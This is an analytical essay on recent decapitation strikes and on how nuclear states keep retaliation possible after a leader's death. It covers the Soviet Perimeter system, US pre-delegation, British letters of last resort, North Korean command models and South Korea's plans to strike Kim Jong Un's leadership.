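# Decapitation strikes since 2020 and the incentive to automate nuclear retaliation

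## How nuclear retaliation can be made to outlast the leader

A decapitation strike is an attack meant to kill, capture or cut off an enemy's leaders so that the state cannot direct its forces. Since 2020 the United States and Israel have carried out several, using precision strikes or raids. The United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, and Israel killed Iran's top commanders in June 2025. In early 2026 Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was captured and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was killed. South Korea has openly planned to strike North Korea's leadership in the same way.

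Iran and Venezuela did not have nuclear weapons, but North Korea and several other states do. The leader of a nuclear-armed state who saw these events might want to ensure that nuclear retaliation would follow even if he died. He could leave orders with people or build a machine that launches when certain conditions hold. News reports often fail to distinguish between these options, although their risks are quite different.

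Both are part of nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, rules, communications and devices a state uses to order, verify, carry out or prevent a nuclear launch.

### Why killing one person can disarm a state

Nuclear deterrence depends on a potential attacker expecting retaliation it could not bear, even if its first strike succeeds. Where only one person can order a launch, killing that person before they give the order may prevent retaliation. The missiles would be intact, but their crews would have no valid order to fire them.

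North Korea is the obvious present-day case, because Kim Jong Un keeps the launch decision to himself. *North Korean Nuclear Command and Control* (Smith and Bernstein, 2022), a study for the US National Defense University, compares the arrangements open to him. Its companion essay for 38 North, *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, argues that unless Kim can pass launch authority beyond himself, an operation against him personally could neutralise the whole arsenal. Sole authority makes him the most valuable target in the country. It also gives him a reason to fire early in a crisis, while he still can, a pressure strategists call "use or lose".

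An attacker can prevent retaliation without killing anyone if it can break the links between the leader and the missiles. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995) collects interviews with retired Soviet officials who had worried about this. One of them, the missile tester A. S. Kalashnikov, had compared the two superpowers' command systems for the Soviet General Staff, the country's highest military body. He counted eight fully protected command centres on the American side and none on the Soviet side, where a single military cable joined Moscow to the Far East. He calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2% of its missiles after an all-out nuclear attack. Two Soviet research institutes gave figures of 6% and 10%. Kalashnikov thought that even among silos that survived, only two in a hundred would launch a missile, because they would lack a working system to order the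 launch.

Soviet officers also doubted, with some reason, that their political leaders would react quickly and firmly enough to warning of an attack. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) recounts a 1972 exercise in which the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, trembled when an officer told him to push a button, and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. Brezhnev had a massive stroke in January 1976 and did almost nothing afterwards, so a launch procedure that depended on him was fragile whether or not the United States attacked.

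### The always/never problem

Giving the launch decision to more people, or to a machine, fixes this weakness but creates another. Nuclear planners call the two requirements the "always/never" rule. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), an assessment of the American command system for the Federation of American Scientists, calls them positive and negative control. Positive control means that the country's forces can always use nuclear weapons exactly as ordered. Negative control means that nobody can ever use them without the president's explicit authorisation.

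It is easy to ensure either that nuclear weapons will always be launched when needed or that they will never be launched without authority, but hard to ensure both. If the president keeps every warhead in a vault and carries the only key, nobody will fire one without him, but an enemy who kills him need not fear retaliation. If any officer may launch, retaliation is certain, but sooner or later someone will launch in response to something that was not an attack. The two requirements conflict directly when the president is dead. A strict "never" rule then makes any launch illegitimate, because the only person who could authorise it is gone, even though this is when the "always" rule most requires the weapons to work.

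Current American policy excludes a launch by machine, but it does not quite settle the matter because it presupposes a president who is alive to decide. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress declared that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, promised in the same year to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to such a decision.

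Negative control can also be weaker than it looks. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, wrote that the American and Russian military establishments both held all the codes they needed to order an all-out attack, contrary to the public belief that only presidents had them. If so, generals were kept from launching without presidential approval only by discipline and procedure, not by a lock.

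### Five remedies and what each costs

The least radical remedy is to keep the leader alive and in touch with his forces. Governments build underground command posts, harden antennas and duplicate communication lines. Blair reported that Russia was still building posts deep under the Urals in 1993, with antennas meant to reach submerged submarines after an attack. In November 2020, according to The Moscow Times (2020), Vladimir Putin told officials to keep upgrading the nuclear command system however advanced it already was. Protecting the leader does not change the always/never balance, since the same person still decides. But it works only if the leader is in the bunker when the strike comes, the bunker holds, and he can still reach his forces.

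Devolution passes launch authority to a named successor when the leader is dead or out of reach. Its major advantage is that someone with political authority remains who can stop a war as well as fight one. Smith and Bernstein say it requires a line of succession fixed well before any crisis, lower commanders who know when to obey someone new, successors who understand the arsenal, and a second command centre away from the leader. An enemy may still wonder whether the successor would retaliate or save himself. Another drawback, in a personal dictatorship, is that an official heir is a rival to the leader.

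Even a settled democracy can make mistakes in deciding who may order nuclear retaliation when the president cannot. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes an aide's notes from a March 1964 briefing for President Lyndon Johnson. According to the notes, the vice president would take charge if commanders could not reach the president, and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, would do so if there was no vice president. The country had no vice president at the time, and the notes leave out the Speaker of the House, who was next in line by law.

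Under pre-delegation, the leader authorizes subordinates in advance to launch at their own judgment if stated conditions arise. This works without any link to the capital, and the officers on the spot can fit the response to what has happened, though they may have a poor view of it. Smith and Bernstein say pre-delegation raises the risk of accidental or unintended launch. They also see a political drawback for Kim, since he would be admitting that others are fit to make the gravest decision in the state. He has replaced his senior officers at a much higher rate than his father or grandfather did, which suggests he is unlikely to trust them with that decision.

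Two of Smith and Bernstein's five models are variants on this theme. Under "delegation", Kim orders nuclear use himself, then lets the military decide how to carry it out. This fails if a strike kills him before he gives the order, and if he gives it too soon, he may lose control of a crisis he could have survived. Under the "hybrid" model, a few elite units with short-range weapons are authorized in advance to use them, while Kim alone controls the missiles that can reach Japan, Guam or the continental United States. The pressure to divide authority in some way like this has grown with the battlefield arsenal. After North Korea rolled out 50 new nuclear-capable launchers in February 2026, Robert Kelly, a political scientist at Pusan National University, argued that a war that isolated Pyongyang could leave these weapons unusable unless front-line commanders already had the risky authority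 to use them on their own.

A pre-set order leaves much less to subordinates, who carry out a launch order that the leader fixed in advance. Smith and Bernstein call this the "automatic" model, a label that has caused much confusion. They mean that no surviving official is supposed to reconsider the plan, not that a machine makes the decision. Kim would give his commanders a recorded or pre-programmed order when he feared that an attack might remove him. Officers would transmit it, and crews would fire the available weapons from chosen sites at chosen targets. Of the five models, Smith and Bernstein judged this one the closest to the nuclear law that North Korea adopted in September 2022.

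A pre-set order appeals to a ruler who trusts nobody. It needs no heir and no independent-minded general, and it lets him keep warheads and missiles apart, under separate chains of command, until a crisis. But the war that comes may differ from the one he imagined when he set it. The order suits only a single all-out strike, with little thought for what follows. It also depends on somebody passing it down under bombardment, and an enemy who doubts that anyone could will still be tempted to kill the leader.

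Under fully automated retaliation, a machine launches nuclear weapons when preset conditions are met, without a further human decision. A successor's loss of nerve or a crew's refusal therefore cannot prevent the launch. But the system could also produce a false trigger, which is a retaliatory launch when no decapitation strike has taken place. The machine's designers must foresee everything else that could meet its conditions, because nobody is there to notice a mistake.

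### How Perimeter works

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine. Perimeter, which Western writers call the Dead Hand, is a system for passing on launch orders after the leadership is gone. It entered service in the mid-1980s, and Russia still has it. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, describes it as a backup to Kazbek, the ordinary command system, whose portable terminals are the nuclear briefcases. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each hold a briefcase, and launch crews need a code from at least two of them. Perimeter is meant for use if an enemy disables Kazbek by killing all three officials or wrecking the network behind the briefcases.

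Blair pieced together how it worked from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and US officials corroborated key details. He started with an exercise on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart.

By most accounts, Perimeter is dormant until someone at the top is alarmed enough to switch it on. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a coded message to a radio station in a bunker outside Moscow. The message contains part of the unlock codes that normally prevent lower ranks from launching missiles, and without it the station cannot produce a valid order.

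Once active, the system monitors sensors for signs of nuclear explosions. Soviet officials later said these signs included light, seismic shock, radiation and changes in air density. It is unclear whether a conventional strike on the leadership would register.

Perimeter then tests its links with the General Staff to check whether anyone is left in charge. Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, explained that the system shuts down if the line is open and 15 minutes to an hour passes with no further sign of attack, because officials who can order retaliation must still be alive. If there have been nuclear explosions and the line is dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

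The journalist David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* describes a duty crew of three officers in a globe-shaped concrete bunker deep underground. According to a passage from the book in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, the officers could fire the command missiles if they had received permission from above beforehand, had seismic evidence of nuclear strikes, and had lost all communications.

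A command missile carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. A buried low-frequency antenna transmits its launch order to sites as far as 600 miles away. The missile then flies over the country's missile fields for about half an hour, transmitting signals that fire the nuclear missiles below. According to Blair, these signals can bypass local crews and reach the weapons directly, even missiles on trucks. In the 1984 exercise, an SS-20 took off from a test site at Kapustin Yar and relayed the order to an SS-18, which left its silo and flew towards a target area in Kamchatka. The crew in the bunker could not take the order back, and Hoffman, quoted in The Independent's *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, notes that nobody could recall the command missiles after launch.

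Yarynich defended the design as a way to prevent hasty launches. A Soviet leader facing an ambiguous warning had minutes to choose between launching on what might be a false alarm and losing the power to launch at all. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait. If the alarm was false, no warhead would land and no retaliation would follow. The argument is good but incomplete. It fits the interviews collected by Hines, which show that the Soviet high command leaned towards striking first in the 1960s partly because it doubted that its command system would survive. But switching the system on removes part of the protection against error. Blair thought that the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know and clearly higher in a crisis, the only time anyone would activate the system.

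### Do people still decide?

Accounts of how automated the Soviet system was conflict, sometimes directly. In 1993 Blair wrote that a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was totally automated. By contrast, Hoffman writes in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* that Soviet planners drew up a fully automatic system, had second thoughts, and built a semi-automatic one that left the choice to three officers. Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, held that automatic launch was deployed and remains so. *Key points from The Dead Hand, David E. Hoffman* records this disagreement without resolving it.

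The Soviet witnesses also disagree about whether an automatic trigger was deployed. Burr and Savranskaya published interviews that an American defence contractor had conducted with them around the end of the Soviet Union. General Andrian Danilevich, who had worked on doctrine for the General Staff, said that the Soviets explored automatic triggers, found them too dangerous and unreliable, and halted the work. Several others, including Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, said that the Soviets did deploy the automatic trigger, for activation only in a crisis. Yet Viktor Surikov, from the missile industry's leading research institute, recalled that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had rejected the automatic design on Korobushin's advice.

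The commander of Russia's rocket forces said in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Viktor Yesin, a retired chief of staff of the same forces, later said that it had been improved, in an interview that the blog Russian Defense Policy translated in *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*. Neither man explained who or what makes the final choice. Ryabikhin mentions unconfirmed reports that software using artificial intelligence is at the system's core, but acknowledges that most of what circulates about Perimeter is rumour.

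The weight of evidence favours a human crew. Hoffman's account is more detailed, Danilevich was well placed to know, and Blair himself was describing the system as semi-automatic by 2007. The dispute may also be partly about wording. Blair's team carrying out mechanical procedures and Hoffman's three officers could be the same people, with Blair treating them as operators and Hoffman as judges. If their instructions are to fire whenever three conditions hold, and they have no means of learning anything more, their position is close to that of officers carrying out a pre-set order, although they could still refuse, unlike a machine. The later stages are less disputed. In Blair's account, once the command missiles are in the air, no human intervenes between the signal and the launch.

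### American and British arrangements

The United States also built command missiles. In its Emergency Rocket Communications System, some Minuteman missiles carried radio transmitters that would have broadcast launch orders to American forces from high altitude. The hardware resembled Perimeter's, but it was designed only to transmit an order if ground stations and cables were gone, and someone with authority still had to give that order.

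The United States prepared for the possibility that the president could not order retaliation by authorising commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, a policy known as pre-delegation. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) traces the policy from the mid-1950s, when President Dwight Eisenhower first gave advance approval for nuclear weapons in air defence. In May 1957 he approved a much broader authorisation, which allowed the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command, among others, to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked the United States or major American forces and there was no time or no means to reach the president. This included conventional attacks. If Warsaw Pact troops had overrun American forces in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the American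 commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons.

Eisenhower knew what he was risking and spent much of 1958 and 1959 tightening the instructions. He remarked at one meeting that letting a local commander decide "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The version for the bomber force survives in part as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. It required each commander to make sure he did not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and the authority lapsed as soon as he could reach the president or a lawful stand-in. Like Perimeter's sensors and its check on the line to the General Staff, these clauses guard against a false trigger, but they rely on an officer to make sure.

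Johnson inherited the policy, which his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, described for him in September 1964 in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons*. In two of the four emergencies it covered, an air or space attack on the United States and an imminent missile attack from the sea, commanders could use nuclear weapons without calling the president if the delay would let the attack through. In the other two, a nuclear attack on the country and a major assault on American forces abroad, they had to make every effort to reach him before retaliating. The difference followed from Eisenhower's belief that a nuclear weapon that hit only military forces, in the upper air or on the high seas, was much less serious than one that destroyed cities.

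By 1968 Johnson's advisers considered the instructions, codenamed "Furtherance", hazardous. Burr found that if the president died or disappeared during an attack, they prescribed a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, or if one of the two countries had nothing to do with it. The advisers proposed a limited response against the country responsible, and conventional weapons in reply to a conventional attack. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, told Johnson that the old arrangement "was dangerous", according to meeting notes that the National Security Archive obtained. Johnson approved the change the next day.

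The older instructions are hard to reconcile with Bundy's summary, in which the response to an attack on American forces abroad excluded strikes on Soviet territory. Nobody outside government can say whether the rules changed between 1964 and 1968 or whether Bundy simplified them, because so much of the text is still secret. Burr calls the full response "automatic" and "nearly automatic", although no machine was involved. Like Smith and Bernstein, he uses the word for people following a plan that leaves them no room to reconsider. Under this plan, they would have had to destroy China in response to Soviet actions.

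Blair thought the American arrangements were also a doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry" and launch authority in more hands. American commanders could act on much the same evidence that would trigger Perimeter: lost contact with the national leadership and nuclear detonations at home. He believed that pre-delegation lasted in some form until at least the mid-1980s. From the Carter and Reagan years onwards, the government also invested in continuity of government, meaning plans that combine protection and devolution to keep a lawful successor alive and in command. It is not publicly known whether these plans have replaced pre-delegation.

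Each new British prime minister writes letters of last resort, one for the commander of each submarine that carries nuclear missiles. The letter stays sealed in a safe on board unless the commander concludes that an attack has destroyed the government. A letter that tells the commander to retaliate is a pre-set order, while one that tells him to use his own judgment is pre-delegation. A prime minister can also order him not to fire. The letters are secret, so an enemy cannot know which instruction they contain. The system works because submarines at sea are hard to find, so the crew does not have to act quickly. Kim, for one, does not have that advantage.

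### What pushes a state towards people or machines

The Soviet Union and the United States feared much the same attack but prepared for it differently. In *Dead Hand of Revenge* (2026), Stanford political scientist X Zhang compares Perimeter, which the Soviet Union developed between 1974 and 1985, with the American rocket system and continuity planning. Zhang attributes the choice between pre-delegation and automation to domestic politics, national cultures of risk, and a trade-off between revenge and deterrence.

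An arrangement to retaliate after a leader's death can deter an attack only if the enemy knows about it and believes in it, though it can be used for revenge even if it is secret. Oddly, both superpowers hid theirs. Moscow kept Perimeter top secret for years. Eisenhower's instructions did not come to light until the early 1980s, and the Defense Department took nearly two more decades to release details. A secret arrangement can still reassure the leader who has it and perhaps, as Yarynich argued, keep him from firing too soon.

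Domestic politics matters because every human remedy requires trust in particular people. Eisenhower could share authority with his commanders because he was confident they would not overstep their instructions. A ruler who fears a coup has more to lose from a general with launch powers than from a machine. Risk culture concerns whether a state fears a failure to retaliate more than an unintended launch. According to Danilevich's testimony, the Soviet General Staff considered full automation and was frightened by it, which complicates any simple account of the Soviet side. Because the Cold War cases cover only two countries and involve three explanatory factors, they can illustrate Zhang's argument better than they can prove it.

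The claim that recent decapitation strikes push nuclear-armed states towards automated retaliation is really a chain of five claims:

1. A strike shows that an attacker can find and reach a country's leaders.
2. A nuclear-armed leader elsewhere concludes that he is exposed too.
3. He believes that nuclear retaliation depends on his being alive and in contact with his forces.
4. He changes his command arrangements as a result.
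5. He chooses a machine over people.

Decapitation strikes may not lead a nuclear-armed leader to automate retaliation. If a leader is killed in a state without nuclear weapons, he may conclude that his own arsenal keeps him safe, and so want more warheads but leave the command system alone. He may already have a successor or submarine crews with sealed orders who could retaliate after his death. If he is frightened, he may dig a deeper bunker, move house more often or purge his bodyguards, none of which changes who can launch. Even if he does change the launch arrangements, the Cold War offers little evidence that he would automate them. The United States relied on people, and the better evidence suggests that the Soviet Union designed an automated system but then included three officers in the launch process.

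The last two claims are also the hardest to find evidence for. The word "automatic" in a law or speech proves little, because it has often meant officers obeying orders, not a machine. A government's silence doesn't prove much either, since American commanders held advance authority to use nuclear weapons for more than twenty years before the public learned of it.

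## Plans to kill North Korea's leaders, 2016 to 2026

South Korean officials have said since September 2016 that their military might try to kill North Korea's leaders, so those leaders do not have to infer the threat from events in Iran or Venezuela. That month, after the North's fifth nuclear test, the South's defence ministry presented Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation (KMPR) to the National Assembly. Under this plan, the South would respond to an attack by striking the North's leadership, including Kim Jong Un, with conventional missiles and special forces. The details are classified, but an unnamed military source described the plan to the Yonhap news agency. Missiles and high-explosive shells would destroy every part of Pyongyang where the leaders might be hiding, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea unveils plan to raze Pyongyang* (2016), which carried the Yonhap story.

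The idea predates that nuclear test. In 2010 North Korea sank the South Korean warship Cheonan and shelled Yeonpyeong Island, and Seoul and Washington avoided major retaliation because they feared a wider war. *From Punishment to Denial*, a Quincy Institute policy brief, traces the change to this episode. Many officials in both capitals decided they had been too passive, and the South Korean government of the time adopted a doctrine of heavy retaliation even for small attacks.

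Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation (KMPR) is one part of what South Korea's Ministry of National Defense called a "three-axis system" in its 2016 white paper. Kill Chain is the plan to find and destroy North Korean missiles, and if necessary command posts, before the North can use them. Korea Air and Missile Defense would shoot down any missiles the North still launched, and KMPR would punish the leaders who ordered the attack.

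The special forces unit took longer to organise than the first reports suggested. Yonhap's sources said in September 2016 that the military already had a unit for attacking the North's leaders. Later that month the defence minister, Han Min-koo, told lawmakers only that there was "a plan" to assemble one, according to AKIpress' *South Korea confirms it has military plan to remove North's Kim Jong-un* (2016). A year later, the day after the North's sixth nuclear test, Han's successor promised a special forces brigade by the end of 2017. Defence officials called it a "decapitation unit", according to a New York Times report excerpted by OODA Loop. The army formed the brigade that year. Governments normally keep quiet about units that train to kill a foreign leader, but this one could deter Kim only if he knew about it.

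The plan has survived several changes of government. President Moon Jae-in, who was negotiating with Kim, gave it the vaguer name "Overwhelming Response". His successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, restored the old name and put new effort into the planning. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, recounts this history in *South Korea's "Decapitation" Strategy Against North Korea Has More Risks Than Benefits* (2022).

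On 1 October 2024 Yoon also opened a Strategic Command. According to Asia Business Daily, it puts South Korea's ballistic missiles, stealth fighters and larger submarines under one headquarters. The command also plans with American forces how to combine South Korean conventional weapons with American nuclear ones. Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, scoffed that it "does not possess one single strategic weapon" (The Washington Times, 2024). She was right that all its weapons are conventional, which is largely why South Korea aims them at North Korea's leaders.

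The same day, the army paraded the Hyunmoo-5, a ballistic missile with a warhead of eight or nine tons. Korea Daily's *South Korea flexes military muscle on Armed Forces Day* linked the missile directly to KMPR and to the bunkers where North Korea's leaders might hide. Yoon used the occasion to warn the North that using nuclear weapons would end its regime.

He was borrowing from the first Trump administration's Nuclear Posture Review, a formal statement of nuclear policy, which declared in 2018 that the Kim regime could not use nuclear weapons and survive. The Biden administration repeated this in 2022. Earlier reviews had threatened retaliation for nuclear attacks without naming North Korea. Like KMPR, the American declaration applies only after North Korea has used a nuclear weapon. It leaves open whether the regime would end through an invasion, a nuclear strike or the killing of Kim.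 The United States also sent nuclear-capable bombers to joint exercises more often, and in July 2023 it resumed submarine visits that had stopped in the 1980s.

### The policy under Lee Jae-myung

Lee Jae-myung, who became president in June 2025, wants better relations with the North. Davenport (2025), in *North and South Korea Invest in New Missiles*, noted that he had toned down his predecessors' rhetoric but seemed ready to continue their military investments. In October 2025 his defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, said South Korea needed many Hyunmoo-5s to create a "balance of terror" with the North. He also spoke of having enough missiles for an "overwhelming response", the phrase Moon's government had used for KMPR. The army had started to deploy the missile by January 2026, according to Report's *S.Korea begins deployment of 'monster' Hyunmoo-5 missile* (2026). The Defense Post expects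 deployment to finish by 2030.

Official statements in 2026 have said little about killing North Korea's leaders. In March, Ahn gave parliament six priorities for the year, ranging from military readiness to soldiers' welfare. The defence ministry's summary, *Fully Committed to Building an Advanced, Strong Military Trusted by the People* (2026), does not name KMPR. This is weak evidence of a change in policy, since the summary does not name Kill Chain or missile defence either.

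Lee usually talks about self-reliance, and the United States has given him reasons to. Amid a controversy in March over American air defence batteries leaving South Korea, he insisted that deterrence of the North was intact (Ji 2026, *President Lee says South Korea's deterrence intact*). In August President Trump ordered the Pentagon to scale down Ulchi Freedom Shield, a major annual joint exercise. Lee responded that South Korea would be a more valuable ally if it built up its own strength (Kim Ji-eun 2026, *Segye Ilbo*). He also wants South Korea to regain wartime command of its forces from the United States before his term ends in 2030.

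Lee sent his clearest signal on 8 October 2026, less than three weeks after a landmine severely injured two South Korean soldiers near the border. Seoul blamed the North, which denied responsibility, and critics accused Lee of reacting too timidly. The Korea Times' *S. Korea conducts 1st test launch of hypersonic glide vehicle* (2026) reports that he watched the test of a weapon that separates from its booster rocket and glides to its target at very high speed, changing course on the way. His spokesperson said it could make surprise precision strikes and hit critical targets anywhere on the peninsula. Lee then inspected a Hyunmoo-5, and his office used the missile's name in a press statement for the first time. The government had previously called it only a "high-power missile".

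None of these statements withdraws the threat to the North's leaders, and the president's decision to be photographed with the missile built to reach their bunkers suggests he does not want to withdraw it. His milder tone has not softened Pyongyang's. In September 2026 North Korea warned that South Korean and American cooperation against weapons of mass destruction could trigger a nuclear response (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea warns US-ROK WMD cooperation could trigger nuclear response*). By November it was accusing the two allies of rehearsing a nuclear attack in their exercises (Chung, 2026, *North Korea slams US-ROK drills, accusing allies of rehearsing nuclear use*).

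### Why Pyongyang cannot tell retaliation from a first strike

On paper, KMPR and Kill Chain differ in timing. South Korea would use Kill Chain when its intelligence agencies confirmed that an attack was imminent, and KMPR in response to a nuclear attack, according to C4ISRNET's *South Korea to create new command that would control strategic weapons*.

If South Korea would only retaliate, Kim can stay alive by not using nuclear weapons. But if it might strike first, his life depends on what South Korean intelligence officers believe he is about to do, and they could be wrong. In a crisis, he would probably disperse his missiles to protect them, which could look much like preparing to launch them.

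South Korean officials blurred the distinction between retaliation and preemption from the start. The source who described KMPR to Yonhap in 2016 said that the bombardment would begin as soon as the North showed "any signs" of using a nuclear weapon. Han told parliament that the South would respond when the enemy's intention to use nuclear missiles became clear. Although the plan has "retaliation" in its name, a strike on those terms would come before any nuclear attack.

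The forces also overlap. An official told The Korea Times (2024) that Strategic Command would develop both KMPR and Kill Chain, while the air force would remain in charge of missile defence. A Hyunmoo missile can destroy the same bunker before or after a North Korean launch, so Kim cannot tell from the missile which plan it is for.

The way South Korea has based some of its other missiles suggests that it might fire first. The analysts Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis used satellite images to identify nine concrete bunkers, built in 2024 at three sites, with room for 304 short-range missiles. The bunkers are above ground and close together. In *KTSSMing Them Softly* (2026), Eveleth calculates that one North Korean missile with a 10-kiloton nuclear warhead would have a better than 99% chance of destroying all three bunkers at a site. Eveleth and Lewis think it more likely that South Korea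 plans to fire the missiles before the North can hit them than that it assumed the North would not use nuclear weapons against them. The chairman of South Korea's Joint Chiefs said the missiles would allow the country to "proactively respond", which Eveleth and Lewis read as a euphemism for striking first.

These missiles are a limited threat to Kim himself, because their range is 180 kilometres and Pyongyang is roughly 220 kilometres from the nearest of the three sites. Their obvious targets are the North's artillery positions. But Kim would have to wonder whether a country prepared to strike his artillery first with 300 missiles would also try to kill him.

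Once a war had begun, Kim might mistake an ordinary attack for an attempt on his life. Panda gives the example of a South Korean strike on an underground site when Kim is nearby. South Korea may not know he is there, but Kim knows that it has promised to kill him. The Quincy Institute argues that North Korea could also misread retaliation that South Korea considers measured, such as destroying a single military installation in response to a border clash, as the start of a campaign against the regime.

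South Korea could reduce the confusion by renouncing first strikes, but some analysts favor them. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2025) argued for precision strikes as a last resort when there are clear signs of imminent nuclear use, and contrasted this approach with KMPR's "reactive logic".

### What a successful strike would require

To prevent nuclear retaliation by killing Kim, an attacker would have to find him, reach him wherever he was sheltering, and do both before he could send an order.

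Finding Kim may be the hardest part. Panda doubts that South Korea has the surveillance to track one man reliably during a war, especially as Kim has many homes around the country. The United States, with far better intelligence, tried and failed to kill Saddam Hussein at the start of the Iraq war in 2003. South Korea would also need American help, and Lee (2026), in *South Korea seeks military sovereignty, but still needs Uncle Sam*, calls American intelligence indispensable to South Korea's defence. Panda's objection has weakened somewhat since Israel killed Iran's commanders in June 2025. Eveleth recalls that when he and Lewis submitted their article, before those killings, some readers might have found the idea of a successful decapitation strike fanciful.

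Even if South Korea knew which bunker Kim was in, it might not be able to destroy it. The Hyunmoo-5 can reportedly reach targets more than 100 metres underground, but experts cited by C4Defence cautioned that it was not certain to destroy the North's deepest and strongest facilities. Ahn claimed that 15 to 20 of the missiles would be about as destructive as a nuclear warhead, but this is true only of a very small nuclear warhead. Twenty Hyunmoo-5 warheads weigh at most 180 tons, so even if they were made entirely of explosive, they would have less than a fiftieth of the yield that Eveleth assumed for a North Korean short-range missile. The comparison makes more sense for an attack on a single bunker, because the Hyunmoo-5 burrows into the ground before it explodes.

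Speed matters because Kim may need only moments to order a launch. CNAS (2017), an American think tank, examined how the United States might attack North Korea to stop it acquiring a working nuclear force. A decapitation strike would have to paralyse the leadership before it could organise a response, while other strikes destroyed the weapons. Surprise would help, and South Korea's new glide vehicle should be harder to track than an ordinary ballistic missile. But Kim may already have ordered his officers to launch if he is killed, in which case killing him, even by surprise, would start the nuclear attack that the strike was meant to prevent. An attacker cannot easily find out beforehand whether such an order exists.

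These demands make KMPR hardest to carry out after a North Korean nuclear attack, which is when South Korea says it would be used. Kim would then expect retaliation, would probably be deep underground, and might already have ordered further launches. The best chance of killing him would come earlier, before he had gone into hiding or given any orders. A planner concerned mainly with whether the strike would work would therefore favour striking first, so Kim has reason to fear a first strike.

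### Does the threat deter Kim or make him fire sooner?

South Korea justifies these plans by pointing to its lack of nuclear weapons. The source who described KMPR in 2016 called it the most the military could do without them. In 2025 Ahn made the same argument for the Hyunmoo-5, noting that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the country from having a nuclear arsenal (RBC-Ukraine, *South Korea deploys secret missile to counter North Korea*, 2025). The United States promises to defend South Korea with its nuclear weapons, but people in South Korean defence circles often ask whether an American president would risk a nuclear attack on Los Angeles to save Seoul.

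A country with only conventional weapons has to threaten something its enemy cannot bear to lose. According to Panda, who opposes the policy, the reasoning is that Kim rules alone, so he might accept heavy damage to his army or economy if he thought limited nuclear use would win him a war. He is less likely to accept his own death. If he did start using nuclear weapons, killing him quickly might also stop him from using more.

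The policy's record offers this case some support. The Quincy Institute, which is also critical, accepts that threats of punishment have deterred North Korea from invading the South or attacking it with nuclear weapons. But KMPR's contribution is hard to judge, because the North also did neither between the end of the Korean War in 1953 and 2016.

Panda replies that the threat made more sense when North Korea had a smaller and cruder arsenal. It has since built more accurate missiles and set out to develop battlefield nuclear weapons. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates the arsenal at 60 to 100 weapons and describes exercises that simulate nuclear strikes on the South's airbases, ports and command posts. In a war, Kim could use a few small weapons against the missile bases and headquarters that a KMPR strike would depend on. If he believed that South Korea was about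 to kill him, he would have little reason to wait. Panda particularly worries about a failed attempt, because Kim would then know that his enemies' aims were no longer limited.

The best defence of South Korea's policy is that Kim would have most of these fears anyway, because the United States has also threatened to end his regime and has more ways to attack him. If South Korea gave up KMPR, it would lose a threat of its own without making him feel much safer. This is a fair answer to the claim that KMPR creates Kim's fear, but it doesn't justify adding to that fear in a crisis, when he might be deciding whether to launch.

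Panda prefers deterrence by denial, which means convincing Kim that a nuclear attack would not achieve its purpose. South Korea would harden and conceal its bases, prepare its civilians and improve its missile defences. It would use the weapons intended to kill Kim against North Korean missile launchers instead. Panda concedes that mobile launchers may be even harder to find than Kim.

Denial has become harder since Panda wrote. *South Korea's missile defense push raises new questions over wartime stocks* (Park, 2026) questions whether South Korea can make and replace enough interceptors to withstand sustained attacks while its factories fill foreign orders. North Korea has also tested missiles from land and warships this year, and says it has launched them from submarines. *North Korea's diversifying missile arsenal complicates South's defense* (Yi, 2026) reports that some of the tests point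 to efforts to evade interception. But bunkers, dispersal and decoys do not depend on the supply of interceptors, so these problems weaken only part of his proposal.

The Quincy Institute suggests a compromise in which South Korea and the United States would keep the threat of punishment for an invasion or a nuclear attack, but South Korea would scale back its preparations to strike first. This seems the most promising option, because it would still deter Kim from attacking and give him less reason to fire early. The North would be hard to convince, since South Korea would still have the same Hyunmoo missiles. South Korea would need to make changes that the North could see, perhaps starting with the exposed bunkers that Eveleth and Lewis found.

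Panda also expected Kim to delegate some authority over battlefield nuclear weapons to other people, as Eisenhower had, so that they could retaliate if Kim died. He saw hints of this in a June 2022 meeting of North Korea's Central Military Commission. He thought Kim might delegate this authority only during a crisis, to limit the political risk.

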